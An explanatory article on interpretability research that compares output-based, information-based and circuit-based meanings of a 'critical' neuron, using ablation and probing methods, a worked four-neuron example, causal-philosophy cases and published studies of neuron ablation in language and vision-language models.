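# What makes a neuron "critical": effect on a network's predictions versus role in its internal representations

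## Neurons, predictions and the claim that a neuron is critical

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps produce many intermediate numbers, and researchers call the units that produce them neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does from its internal numbers. They often report that a few neurons are "critical", "important" or "key", but they mean different things by these words. Some mean that the network's predictions get worse when they remove the neuron. Others mean that the neuron's activity reveals something about the input, or that the neuron carries out a step in a computation they have traced through the network. A neuron can meet one of these standards without meeting the other two.

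### From activations to predictions

A network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum to get its activation. One common function keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

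The last layer gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. An image classifier has one logit per class ("dog", "sofa"), and a language model has one per token (a word or piece of a word). To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With two possible answers and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities the same, so a neuron can shift every logit without changing the prediction.

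Loss measures how bad a prediction is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. This loss is about 0.13 if that probability was 0.88, and about 2.1 if it was 0.12. Researchers often report perplexity for language models. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines perplexity as the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that always gives the true next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind guess among four tokens. Adding 2.3 to the average loss multiplies perplexity by about ten, so damage looks far larger in perplexity than in loss.

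Today's language models are mostly transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in two steps, leaving out some rescaling for simplicity. If x is the residual stream when it enters a layer, then

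x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) processes each token position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to obtain the logits.

Since each block only adds to the vector, a researcher can write the final vector as a sum with one term for each block and see how much each term contributes to a given logit. An early neuron can therefore affect the prediction both directly, through its own term in the final sum, and indirectly, by changing the input of every later block, which may then add something different.

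### Which number counts as a neuron

In a transformer, "neuron" most often means a hidden unit of an MLP. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to get a long list of activations, and multiplies that list by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as one position in the long list, together with its input and output weights. The input weights determine when the neuron is active. The output weights form a fixed vector, which the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the residual stream.

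Many recent models have a more complicated MLP. It computes two long lists, through a "gate" projection and an "up" projection, multiplies them entry by entry, and then applies a "down" projection to return to the residual stream. Neurons could therefore be counted at several points. Qin and colleagues count units of the gate, up and down projections, and of the attention blocks, as neurons. But an output of the down projection is very different from a hidden unit. It is one coordinate of the vector that the whole MLP block adds to the residual stream, and every hidden unit in the layer contributes to it. Setting that coordinate to zero removes a small part of every hidden unit's contribution, while setting a hidden unit to zero removes all of that unit's contribution and leaves the other units' contributions intact.

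The choice of which units to count as neurons affects the reported numbers. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, removed neurons from LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, until it stopped producing meaningful text. This took five neurons when they removed only units of the gate projection. Their lowest count overall was four, and they found the critical neurons mainly in the down projection.

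Two other units are also called neurons. An attention head computes a short vector for each token before adding anything to the residual stream, and some studies count each entry of that vector as a neuron. In an image network, a neuron is usually a whole feature map, which is the grid of activations produced by sliding one small filter across the image and recording the response at every position. Researchers commonly summarise the map by its average or maximum and remove it by setting the entire grid to zero. A 56 by 56 map holds 3,136 numbers, so removing "one neuron" from an image classifier can be a much bigger operation than removing one from a language model.

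### Ablation, probes and gradients

Ablation, one of three tools that produce most of the evidence about single neurons, replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed or uninformative value and runs the network again. The effect is the change in the output, where "output" can be any single number of interest, such as the logit of the correct answer. Activation patching is similar, but it takes the replacement value from the network's run on a different input.

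A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's activations. The network's weights don't change during this training. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by its activation gives an estimate of how much the output would fall if the activation went to zero. This is faster than ablation, which needs a separate run for each neuron, because one backward calculation through the network gives the gradients of all neurons. However, the estimate can be far off when the output does not change linearly with the activation.

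### Three families of definition

Under an output-based definition, a neuron is critical if changing it changes the network's predictions or loss. Qin and colleagues use the word this way to describe sets of 3 to 45 neurons whose removal ruins a language model's performance.

Under an information-based definition, a neuron is critical if its activation reveals a property of the input or outcome. A car's fuel gauge meets this standard because it shows the driver how much petrol is left. The "reasoning-critical" neurons of *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) fit this definition because the paper selects them by differences in activation between correct and incorrect reasoning.

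Under a circuit-based definition, a neuron is critical if it performs an identifiable step in the computation that produces the output. In a mechanical cash register, the lever that carries a one into the next column would be critical. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare interpretability with neuroscience, use the cash register to separate three levels of explanation: what the machine does (add), how it does it (add the last digits first and carry), and which physical parts perform those steps. A circuit-based claim has to connect a part to a step, so it needs some account of both the procedure and the parts.

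Carrying information about a system is different from affecting what it does. A car runs with its fuel gauge disconnected, and a house's lights need a working fuse even though its condition doesn't indicate who is home. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distinction with language models that refuse harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. Earlier layers may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal, so the two can be correlated without either causing the other. If researchers replace the activations and refusals become more frequent, they have learned that this edit changes refusals under the conditions they tested. They have not yet learned whether they found the mechanism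 of refusal, or whether the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

### Critical for what, and compared with what

Under any of these definitions, a neuron is critical only relative to a task. In an experiment reported in *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), setting "safety-critical" neurons in language models to zero raised the rate of misaligned answers by 13.26% on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. This supports the label, but zeroing the safety-critical neurons also reduced accuracy in mathematics by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for the random neurons. A researcher studying arithmetic could have called the same neurons "mathematics-critical" on equally good grounds.

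The number of critical neurons may also depend heavily on the test images in one model and stay stable in another. Lu and colleagues ran their removal experiment on ten categories of picture. LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after the removal of five gate-projection units in every category. InstructBLIP collapsed after the removal of about 1,200 on pictures of cars, but only after about 10,600 on pictures of trains. The only way to know whether a model's number is stable is to try several sets of inputs.

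Third, whether a neuron counts as critical depends on how damage is measured. Lu and colleagues used perplexity, which tracks whether the text is still fluent, and a score for how well the text matches the picture. They point out that a damaged model can describe a cat in good English when the picture shows a car. The matching score then drops while perplexity barely changes, so the neurons responsible are critical only by the matching score.

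Finally, every ablation compares the network with an altered version that the researcher chooses. Consider a neuron whose activation is close to 5 on every input. Replacing it with zero may make the predictions much worse, because the later layers have adapted to a constant 5. Replacing it with its average changes almost nothing. Both results are valid, because zeroing tests whether the network relies on the value being present at all, while averaging tests whether it relies on the value varying between inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider averaging slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

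They generally prefer copying activations from a carefully chosen second prompt to zeroing them, because copying gives finer control. For example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation disturbs whatever information it holds, while copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. A neuron that only tracks the language of the text could therefore look critical when zeroed but have no effect in the Louvre comparison. The more precise result is also narrower, because it applies only to the kind of prompts compared.

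A complete claim therefore has the form "neuron N is critical for task T on inputs D, as measured by M, when V replaces its activation". A claim based on a probe has no replacement value, but it still needs to specify the property, the inputs, the measure of accuracy and the baseline that the probe has to beat.

### Necessary, sufficient, and what the neuron does

Even a fully specified claim that a neuron is critical can conflate three questions: whether the neuron is necessary for the behaviour, whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and what it contributes to the computation.

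A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if corrupting its activation in a run on a clean input breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if restoring its activation in a run on a corrupted input brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test noising and the second denoising, and they stress that passing one does not imply passing the other. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and only C feeds into the output. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary. Neither is sufficient, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either A or B repairs the output, but corrupting either one does no harm because the other still works. A researcher who used only noising on this second circuit, corrupting one component at a time, would find C and miss both A and B.

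Redundancy of this kind can extend to many components. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching any one of several components can be enough to flip a decision even when ablating any single component does not flip it. The effects of patching and ablation depend on different quantities, and without further assumptions neither limits the other. An ablation that leaves the decision unchanged is therefore weak evidence that a neuron plays no part in it.

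"Sufficient" can also mean something stricter. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, sets every component to zero except a chosen subset and checks whether that subset still reproduces the behaviour. In a denoising test, the rest of the network keeps running, even if on the wrong input, and the restored neuron's effect can depend on all of it. A neuron may therefore easily pass the denoising test but fail when everything around it is set to zero.

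Even after noising and denoising, a researcher may not know what a neuron does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron in the next layer turns the combination of the two words into a higher logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the representations of both words are necessary. Denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient, because its clean activation already includes the effect of everything before it. Neither result shows that the head copies or that the neuron recognises a pair of words. Changing one word at a time would help, because the information that the head passes on should change only with "Nobel", while the neuron should respond to a change in either word.

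## A four-neuron network that each definition ranks differently

In a network small enough to work through by hand, different measures of importance pick out different neurons. The network's input x is 0 or 1, equally often, and the right answer is "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. The four neurons are

A = x

B = x

C = ReLU(x − B − 0.1)

D = 1

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. C depends on both x and B, so the network computes it after B. D is 1 whatever the input. The output is

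y = 0·A + 2B + 2C + 3D

and the network answers "yes" if y exceeds 4.5.

When x = 1, A, B and D are all 1. C is ReLU(1 − 1 − 0.1), which is zero, so y = 2 + 3 = 5. When x = 0, B and C are both zero and y = 3. Both outputs are correct. C becomes active only if something lowers B. If a researcher sets B to zero while x = 1, C rises to 0.9 and adds 1.8 to y, which almost replaces the 2 that came from B.

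| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about x (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost under zero ablation (percentage points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Change in y at x = 1, zero ablation (total effect) | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −3 |
| Change in y at x = 1, mean ablation | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient at x = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Direct effect of removal on y at x = 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
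| Belongs to a two-neuron set that keeps every answer | no | yes | yes | yes |

One bit is the information needed to tell two equally likely inputs apart. A and B always equal x, so each carries the whole bit, while C and D never change, so they carry no information. The ranking by accuracy is very different, with D as the most critical neuron. Without D, y is 2 or 0, so the network always outputs "no" and is wrong half the time. Removing any other single neuron doesn't change accuracy.

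The entries for B differ by a factor of ten. With x fixed at 1, as B falls from 1 to 0.9, C stays at zero and y falls from 5 to 4.8. Below 0.9, C makes up for any further drop in B, and y stays at 4.8. Zero ablation and mean ablation (which sets B to 0.5) both put B in this flat range, so both give −0.2. The gradient is the slope at B = 1, which is 2, so extending it to B = 0 gives a change in y of −2. The direct effect is also −2, because it removes B while holding C at zero.

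For the last row, the researcher keeps two neurons and sets the other two to zero. With B and D, y is still 5 or 3. With C and D, it is 4.8 or 3. Both pairs give the right answer every time, although C does nothing in the intact network. Which pair a researcher finds can depend on the order of the search. A researcher who deletes neurons one at a time, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answers right, ends with C and D if they try B first, or B and D if they try C first. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of this result in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They call a component an OR gate if it works as long as at least one of its inputs does, and show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output needs only one input to each OR gate, which can be any of them.

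### Four reasons for the disagreement

Neuron A carries information that the network doesn't use. Its activation identifies x perfectly, but its output weight is zero and no other neuron depends on it, so changing A can't change y. A probe can't detect this, because its score doesn't depend on A's output weight. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls a part of a network causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output the same.

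Trained networks also hold information that their task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe of one network's sentence vectors still distinguished past from present tense with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors. For the same type of network trained on ordinary data, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%. These probes used whole vectors, so the result applies to a layer and not to any single neuron.

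*Probing the Probing Paradigm* shows that the task did not require tense, which is slightly weaker than showing that the network ignored it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) adds interventions on transformers that processed nested brackets. Probes of these transformers could read the depth of nesting, the distance between positions in the nesting structure, and the "top of the stack" (the latest bracket still open). Removing the directions that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the top of the stack ruined it. The two interventions differ in kind, so their effect sizes are not strictly comparable, but the first is direct evidence that the transformers could do without information that a probe could find.

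D, by contrast, has an activation of 1 on both inputs, so it cannot reveal which one the network received. But the network can never answer "yes" without D, because the other neurons can raise y to 2 at most and the threshold is 4.5. Mean ablation and copying from a run on the other input both miss this because they replace D's activation with the same value. In the terms of *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, D has a level for ablation to remove but no contrast for patching to move.

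Sun, Chen and colleagues found a close counterpart of D in LLaMA2-7B (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). They studied single entries of the residual stream at particular tokens, such as the first token of the text. A few of these entries are up to about 10,000 times the typical size and stay nearly constant from one text to the next. Setting four of them to zero in one early layer cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left it at 68.94%, and zeroing four activations of ordinary size did not lower accuracy. Unlike D, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B varies (its mean is about 2,557 and its standard deviation 141), so the experiment also showed that the model hardly depends on this variation.

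Removing B has little effect on y because C acts as a backup. At x = 1 in the intact network, B adds the 2 that lifts y over the threshold, and C adds nothing. Removing B activates C, so the ablated network still reaches "yes", but by a route that the intact network did not use. The difference between the two runs is therefore only 0.2, which is B's contribution of 2 minus what C adds in its place. Researchers have measured this kind of compensation in real language models too.

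C matters only once B is gone. In the intact network, C is zero on both inputs, so it carries no information, its activation times its gradient is zero, and removing it alone changes nothing. Without B, C carries the full bit about x, and removing it lowers accuracy by 50 points. An explanation of the intact network's answers can leave out C, but anyone who plans to delete B to make the network smaller has to account for it. Methods that look for small working subnetworks can also pick out silent neurons like C in real image classifiers.

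Makelov and colleagues call a part of a network dormant if swapping in its activations from other ordinary inputs changes almost nothing, but some other value would change the output substantially. C, which the intact network never uses, is dormant in this sense. D is also dormant, even though the network can't work without it. Its activation is 1 on every ordinary input, so swapping in the value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to 0 breaks the network.

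Dormant neurons can also mislead researchers who patch directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. One such direction combines A and C in equal parts. Copying its value from the x = 1 run into the x = 0 run sets both neurons to 0.5, because the patch spreads A's difference between the runs across both. C then adds 1 to y, which rises from 3 to 4, half of the real difference in y between the two inputs. Copying either neuron's value alone doesn't change y. Makelov and colleagues built a three-neuron network in which such a patch reproduces the whole effect of changing the input, even though the network normally passes its signal through the third neuron. They found the same illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

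### If removing a neuron changes nothing, was it a cause?

Removing B changes none of the network's answers. Concluding from this that B did not cause them relies on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers take this theory for granted and that their work inherits its problems.

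Philosophers have discussed cases like B and C for decades and call them preemption. B's activity keeps C at zero, and C would have taken over if B had been absent. Similarly, suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, holds his fire. If the first had not acted, the second would have shot the dictator, so the death does not depend on the first assassin's action, even though he killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) covers David Lewis's 1973 theory, in which counterfactual dependence is enough for causation but not necessary for it.

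In overdetermination, by contrast, two causes both occur and either would have been enough alone. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it without the other. If a cause must make a difference by itself, neither rock broke the bottle. The four-neuron network becomes a case of overdetermination if C no longer depends on B, so that C = ReLU(x − 0.1). At x = 1, both neurons are then active and y is 6.8. Removing B lowers y to 4.8 and removing C lowers it to 5, but the answer stays "yes" in both cases. Removing both neurons lowers y to 3 and changes the answer to "no".

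A defender of the inference could say that accuracy is too coarse a measure, since removing B does lower y, by 0.2 in the original network and by 2 in the overdetermined one. Lewis similarly revised his theory in 2000 so that a cause can affect whether, when or how something happens. Mueller accepts that effects in neural networks usually add up, which makes each contributor detectable. He also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But he points out that researchers often keep only components whose effect passes a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 would exclude B from the original network, although B supplied 2. Effects can also level off, so that a second active neuron adds almost nothing to the first and removing either one barely changes the output.

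Lewis's revision also counts too many things as causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach. Eating dinner affects how and when the victim dies, but few people would call it a cause of death. A small change in y that brings the network no closer to a different answer is equally weak evidence that a neuron caused the answer.

Trained language models show some evidence of redundancy. Chen and colleagues studied connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They classed a connection as part of an OR gate if denoising found it and noising did not. Removing one such connection had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed because they had selected connections that noising misses. Stronger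 evidence is that the inputs to each OR gate almost always came from components that earlier research had assigned the same function. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports redundancy among single units. One unit in a language model distinguished function words such as "the" from content words, but ablating its output changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The paper attributes this to many units sharing the feature, and recommends ablating the shared direction instead.

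### Removing neurons together

The most direct way to fix the inference is to remove neurons in groups. Removing B and C together lowers accuracy by 50 points, so a researcher who tests pairs will not dismiss them. Under the amended rule, a neuron is irrelevant if removing it makes no difference, no matter which other neurons have already been removed. A meets this condition, but B and C do not. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a formal definition with a similar result for overdetermination. If lightning and a dropped match are each enough to burn down a forest, then under this definition the two together are the cause of the fire, and each is only part of a cause.

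However, the number of groups grows very quickly. Four neurons form 15 possible groups, while a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. Mueller suggests an approach that takes less computation, which is to raise the activations of inactive neurons as well as ablating active ones. Setting C to 0.9 when x = 0 brings y to 4.8 and changes the answer to "yes", which reveals C's effect without changing B. Noising and denoising together would miss C in this network. Copying B's activation from the x = 1 run into the x = 0 run also produces a "yes", but copying C's does nothing, because C is zero in both runs. In the overdetermined version, where C is active at x = 1, denoising finds both B and C.

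Joint removal also cannot distinguish a cause from its backup, because removing either B or C alone is harmless and removing both is not. The two assassins are just as hard to separate, since the dictator dies if either one acts alone and survives if neither does. In a similar example from Halpern, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. The drinker would have died only with poison and no antidote, so the antidote and the assassin's decision together count as a cause of survival. Most people would deny that the antidote saved anyone. Joint removal likewise counts C as partly responsible for a "yes" to which it contributed nothing.

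Halpern's definition distinguishes the first assassin from the second, and B from C, by holding other parts of the system at their actual values. With C held at zero, removing B lowers y to 3 and changes the answer, so B was a cause. This is the same calculation as the direct effect in the table. Removing C with B held at 1 changes nothing. Lewis's original theory gives the same result by tracing a chain of events. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has already held his fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. In the network, once C is zero, the "yes" depends on B's term in the final sum.

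The first event in a causal chain doesn't always cause the last. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks under a falling boulder. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. A researcher who has shown that one neuron affects a second, and that the second affects the output, therefore still has to test whether the first affects the output.

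Holding C at its actual value works only because C was inactive. In the overdetermined version, C's actual value is 0.9 and removing B leaves the answer at "yes", so the best available description is that B and C caused the answer together. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that we need independent evidence before treating a possible cause as preempted. A researcher can easily get this evidence for a neural network by recording C's activation while the network is intact.

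## Critical as damage to the output when neurons are removed

An output-based claim compares two runs of a network, one intact and one without certain neurons. The ablation effect of a set of neurons S is

effect(S) = loss without S − loss of the intact network

where both losses are averages over the same inputs. With accuracy, the subtraction runs the other way, so that a positive number still means damage. Studies of language models often give the logarithm of a ratio of perplexities, which is the same effect in other units:

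log₁₀(perplexity without S ÷ intact perplexity) = effect(S) ÷ 2.303

A set of neurons is critical if removing it damages the output by more than a threshold that the researcher sets. Whether the set counts as critical also depends on the value that replaces each removed neuron's activation, the measure of damage, the inputs, and whether the researcher removes neurons one at a time or together.

### The value that replaces the activation

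Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and the new value can itself cause damage. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), call this damage "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of the information that the activation carried. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular. Setting it to 0 on a plural sentence gives the later layers wrong information, which can be more harmful than giving them no information. The replacement can also put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

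| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the neuron's average activation over many inputs |
| Resampled | its activation on another input, picked at random |
| Counterfactual | its activation on a matched input that lacks only the detail under study |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage |

Li and Janson proposed the last of these. For a neuron A, the optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises

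average over inputs of loss(prediction with A set to a, intact prediction)

The effect measures how far ablation moves the network's predictions from those of the intact network, whether or not the intact network's predictions were correct.

Like a*, zero, mean and resampled values don't depend on the current input, so each of them deletes all the information the neuron carried about it. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, which by definition can't give a lower loss than a*. Resampling uses many values, and its average loss is the average of their losses, so it can't be lower either. Optimal ablation therefore has the smallest effect of any method that deletes all the information, and any additional effect measured with another of these methods is spoofing.

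Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 Small on sentences that end in one of two names. For the median attention head or MLP block, the effect of optimal ablation was 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resampling effect and 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect. The ranking of the components also depended on the method. The ranking by optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking by counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.59 for the ranking by zero ablation. Heads and blocks are much larger than neurons, so the percentages may not hold for neurons.

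In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama treated single entries of the attention heads' vectors as neurons and removed a random half of them from the language model Mistral 7B. The intact model predicts 60.1% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 51.3% when they set each removed neuron to its most common value, 49.7% when they used its mean and 48.0% when they used zero. It fell to between 17.9% and 27.0% when they used activations from random inputs. The three constants gave similar results because most of these neurons vary symmetrically around zero. The order was different in RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words. When they removed 90% of its neurons, activations from random tokens gave a lower loss than any of the three constants.

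Like mean ablation, optimal ablation misses neurons that the network needs only as a constant, such as D in the four-neuron network. Zero ablation is the crudest method in the table, but it detects them, and the best-known critical neurons in language models seem to be nearly constant.

The choice of damage measure matters as much as the choice of replacement. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few individual weights in the language model OLMo-7B. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test takes the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so a model can still rank the four options after it loses the ability to write an answer itself.

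### How Qin and colleagues searched for critical neurons

Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal raises perplexity at least tenfold. They could not test every set, so they ranked the neurons and removed them starting with the highest-ranked.

To rank them, they converted a 30-token passage from Wikipedia into the vectors that enter the first layer and added strong random noise to these vectors 100 times. A neuron's score is the average distance between its activation on the clean passage and its activation on the noisy versions:

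importance(s) = average of |clean activation of s − noisy activation of s|

This score doesn't measure the effect on the output, so a neuron like A in the four-neuron network could rank highest. It also doesn't adjust for the usual size of a neuron's activations. If noise changes two neurons' activations by the same proportion, one with activations in the thousands will score far above one with activations around 0.2.

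Qin and colleagues first measured the effect on the output in the second stage. They set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, measuring perplexity each time until it had risen tenfold. This finds the shortest stretch from the top of the list that causes the rise. A smaller set further down may cause the same rise, and the stretch may include neurons that contribute nothing but rank above one that does.

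A poor ranking can miss a critical set of neurons completely. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by the size of their activations and by the size of their gradients. Removing as many as 1,000 neurons in these orders raised perplexity only modestly, while removing between three and seven according to the team's own ranking was enough to raise it sharply.

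The choice of passage made little difference once the passage was long enough. For Llama-3.3-70B, passages of fewer than ten tokens gave 10 to 39 neurons, and longer ones always gave seven. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 16 passages in five languages all gave three.

Across 21 models, the search returned between 3 and 45 neurons. These are some of the results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
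|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

The paper's abstract describes a 72-billion-parameter model that collapses, "with perplexity increasing by up to 20 orders of magnitude", but that figure is for Gemma-7B, which is about a tenth of the size. The larger model's perplexity rises by a factor of about 2,200, or a little over three orders of magnitude.

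The number of neurons also depends on the threshold. If the search has to reach a hundredfold rise instead of a tenfold one, the count for Qwen2.5-32B goes from 45 to more than 1,000, while the count for Gemma-7B stays at three. The two models are therefore fragile in very different ways, which can't be seen from the counts at a single threshold.

The abstract also gives a total of over 1.1 billion neurons for the 72-billion-parameter model, but this is hard to check because neither the main text nor the appendix says which units are counted. The fractions in the paper imply more than 200 million neurons for each model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the language model in LLaVA-1.5, which is about that size, has 11,008 gate units and 4,096 down-projection outputs in each of its 32 layers, or about 480,000 in all. Adding the up projection and the attention blocks brings this to roughly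 1.4 million. Counting every unit again at each token position would give a larger number, but the paper doesn't mention counting this way. In their conference slides, Qin and colleagues describe the same tiny fraction as a share of the model's parameters, not its neurons. Even if the model had only a million or so neurons, three would still be a very small share.

### A critical set with no critical member

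For two small models, Qin and colleagues removed every possible combination of the four neurons they had found. The results for Llama-3.2-1B were:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1.6 million |

The effects of removing each of the four neurons alone add up to about 0.09 units of loss. If the joint effect equaled that sum, removing all four would raise perplexity to 19.6. Removing all four actually raises the loss by 11.4 units, more than 100 times the sum. The neurons are critical as a set but not individually, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time would dismiss all four, as they would dismiss B and C in the four-neuron network.

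How critical each of the four neurons appears depends on the order in which they are removed. Perplexity is still below 25 after any three are removed, but removing the fourth raises it to 1.6 million.

The table in Qin and colleagues' paper suggests that the four critical neurons are redundant, because any one of them can almost make up for the loss of the other three. Qin and colleagues instead suggest that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but in that case losing any one would be enough to cause the collapse. The pattern is less even in Llama-3.2-3B, where perplexity is 13.5 when the model is intact, between 15.4 and 30.2 without three of its four critical neurons, and about 387,000 without all four.

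The test proves that neither set contains a smaller one that also causes collapse, but a smaller set could still exist elsewhere in the model. For the 45 neurons of Qwen2.5-32B, testing every subset would take about 35 trillion runs. A partial test would take only 45 runs, each removing 44 of the neurons to see whether keeping the remaining one prevents the damage.

### The same search in vision-language models

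Lu and colleagues ranked neurons by a different score, which multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of its gradient raised to a power α, and averages the result over the images. They set α to 0 for LLaVA-1.5, so that only activation size counts, and to 1 for InstructBLIP. They removed neurons until one more step raised perplexity tenfold and the score for how well the text matched the picture fell to 22 or below.

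LLaVA-1.5 failed abruptly as gate units were removed. On pictures of cars, removing the first four lowered the matching score from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable. Removing the fifth raised perplexity from about 2 to more than 8,000, and the model then failed on plain text as well as on pictures. Removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

At least 1,000 neurons had to be removed to damage InstructBLIP's output, even in the down projection, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. But the two models' neurons were ranked by different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. InstructBLIP's ranking used gradients, and Qin and colleagues found that ranking by gradients misses small critical sets. InstructBLIP may therefore have a small critical set whose neurons ranked low. Lu and colleagues say that their method isn't guaranteed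 to find the smallest set.

Removing units from the vision parts caused a different kind of damage. Both models still wrote fluently but described the wrong thing, and perplexity rose about fivefold at most. This took removing 17% to 30% of the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5, while in InstructBLIP it was enough to remove between 30 and 150 of the 9,216 units in the component that links vision to language. Because vision failed and language did not, the damage helps show what the removed units do, which is much harder to infer when everything fails together.

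### Massive activations and super weights

Researchers had already found that zeroing a handful of activations can ruin a language model. Sun, Chen and colleagues studied one example, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. LLaMA2-13B behaves the same way. Zeroing two of its massive activations raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their mean values left it at 4.88.

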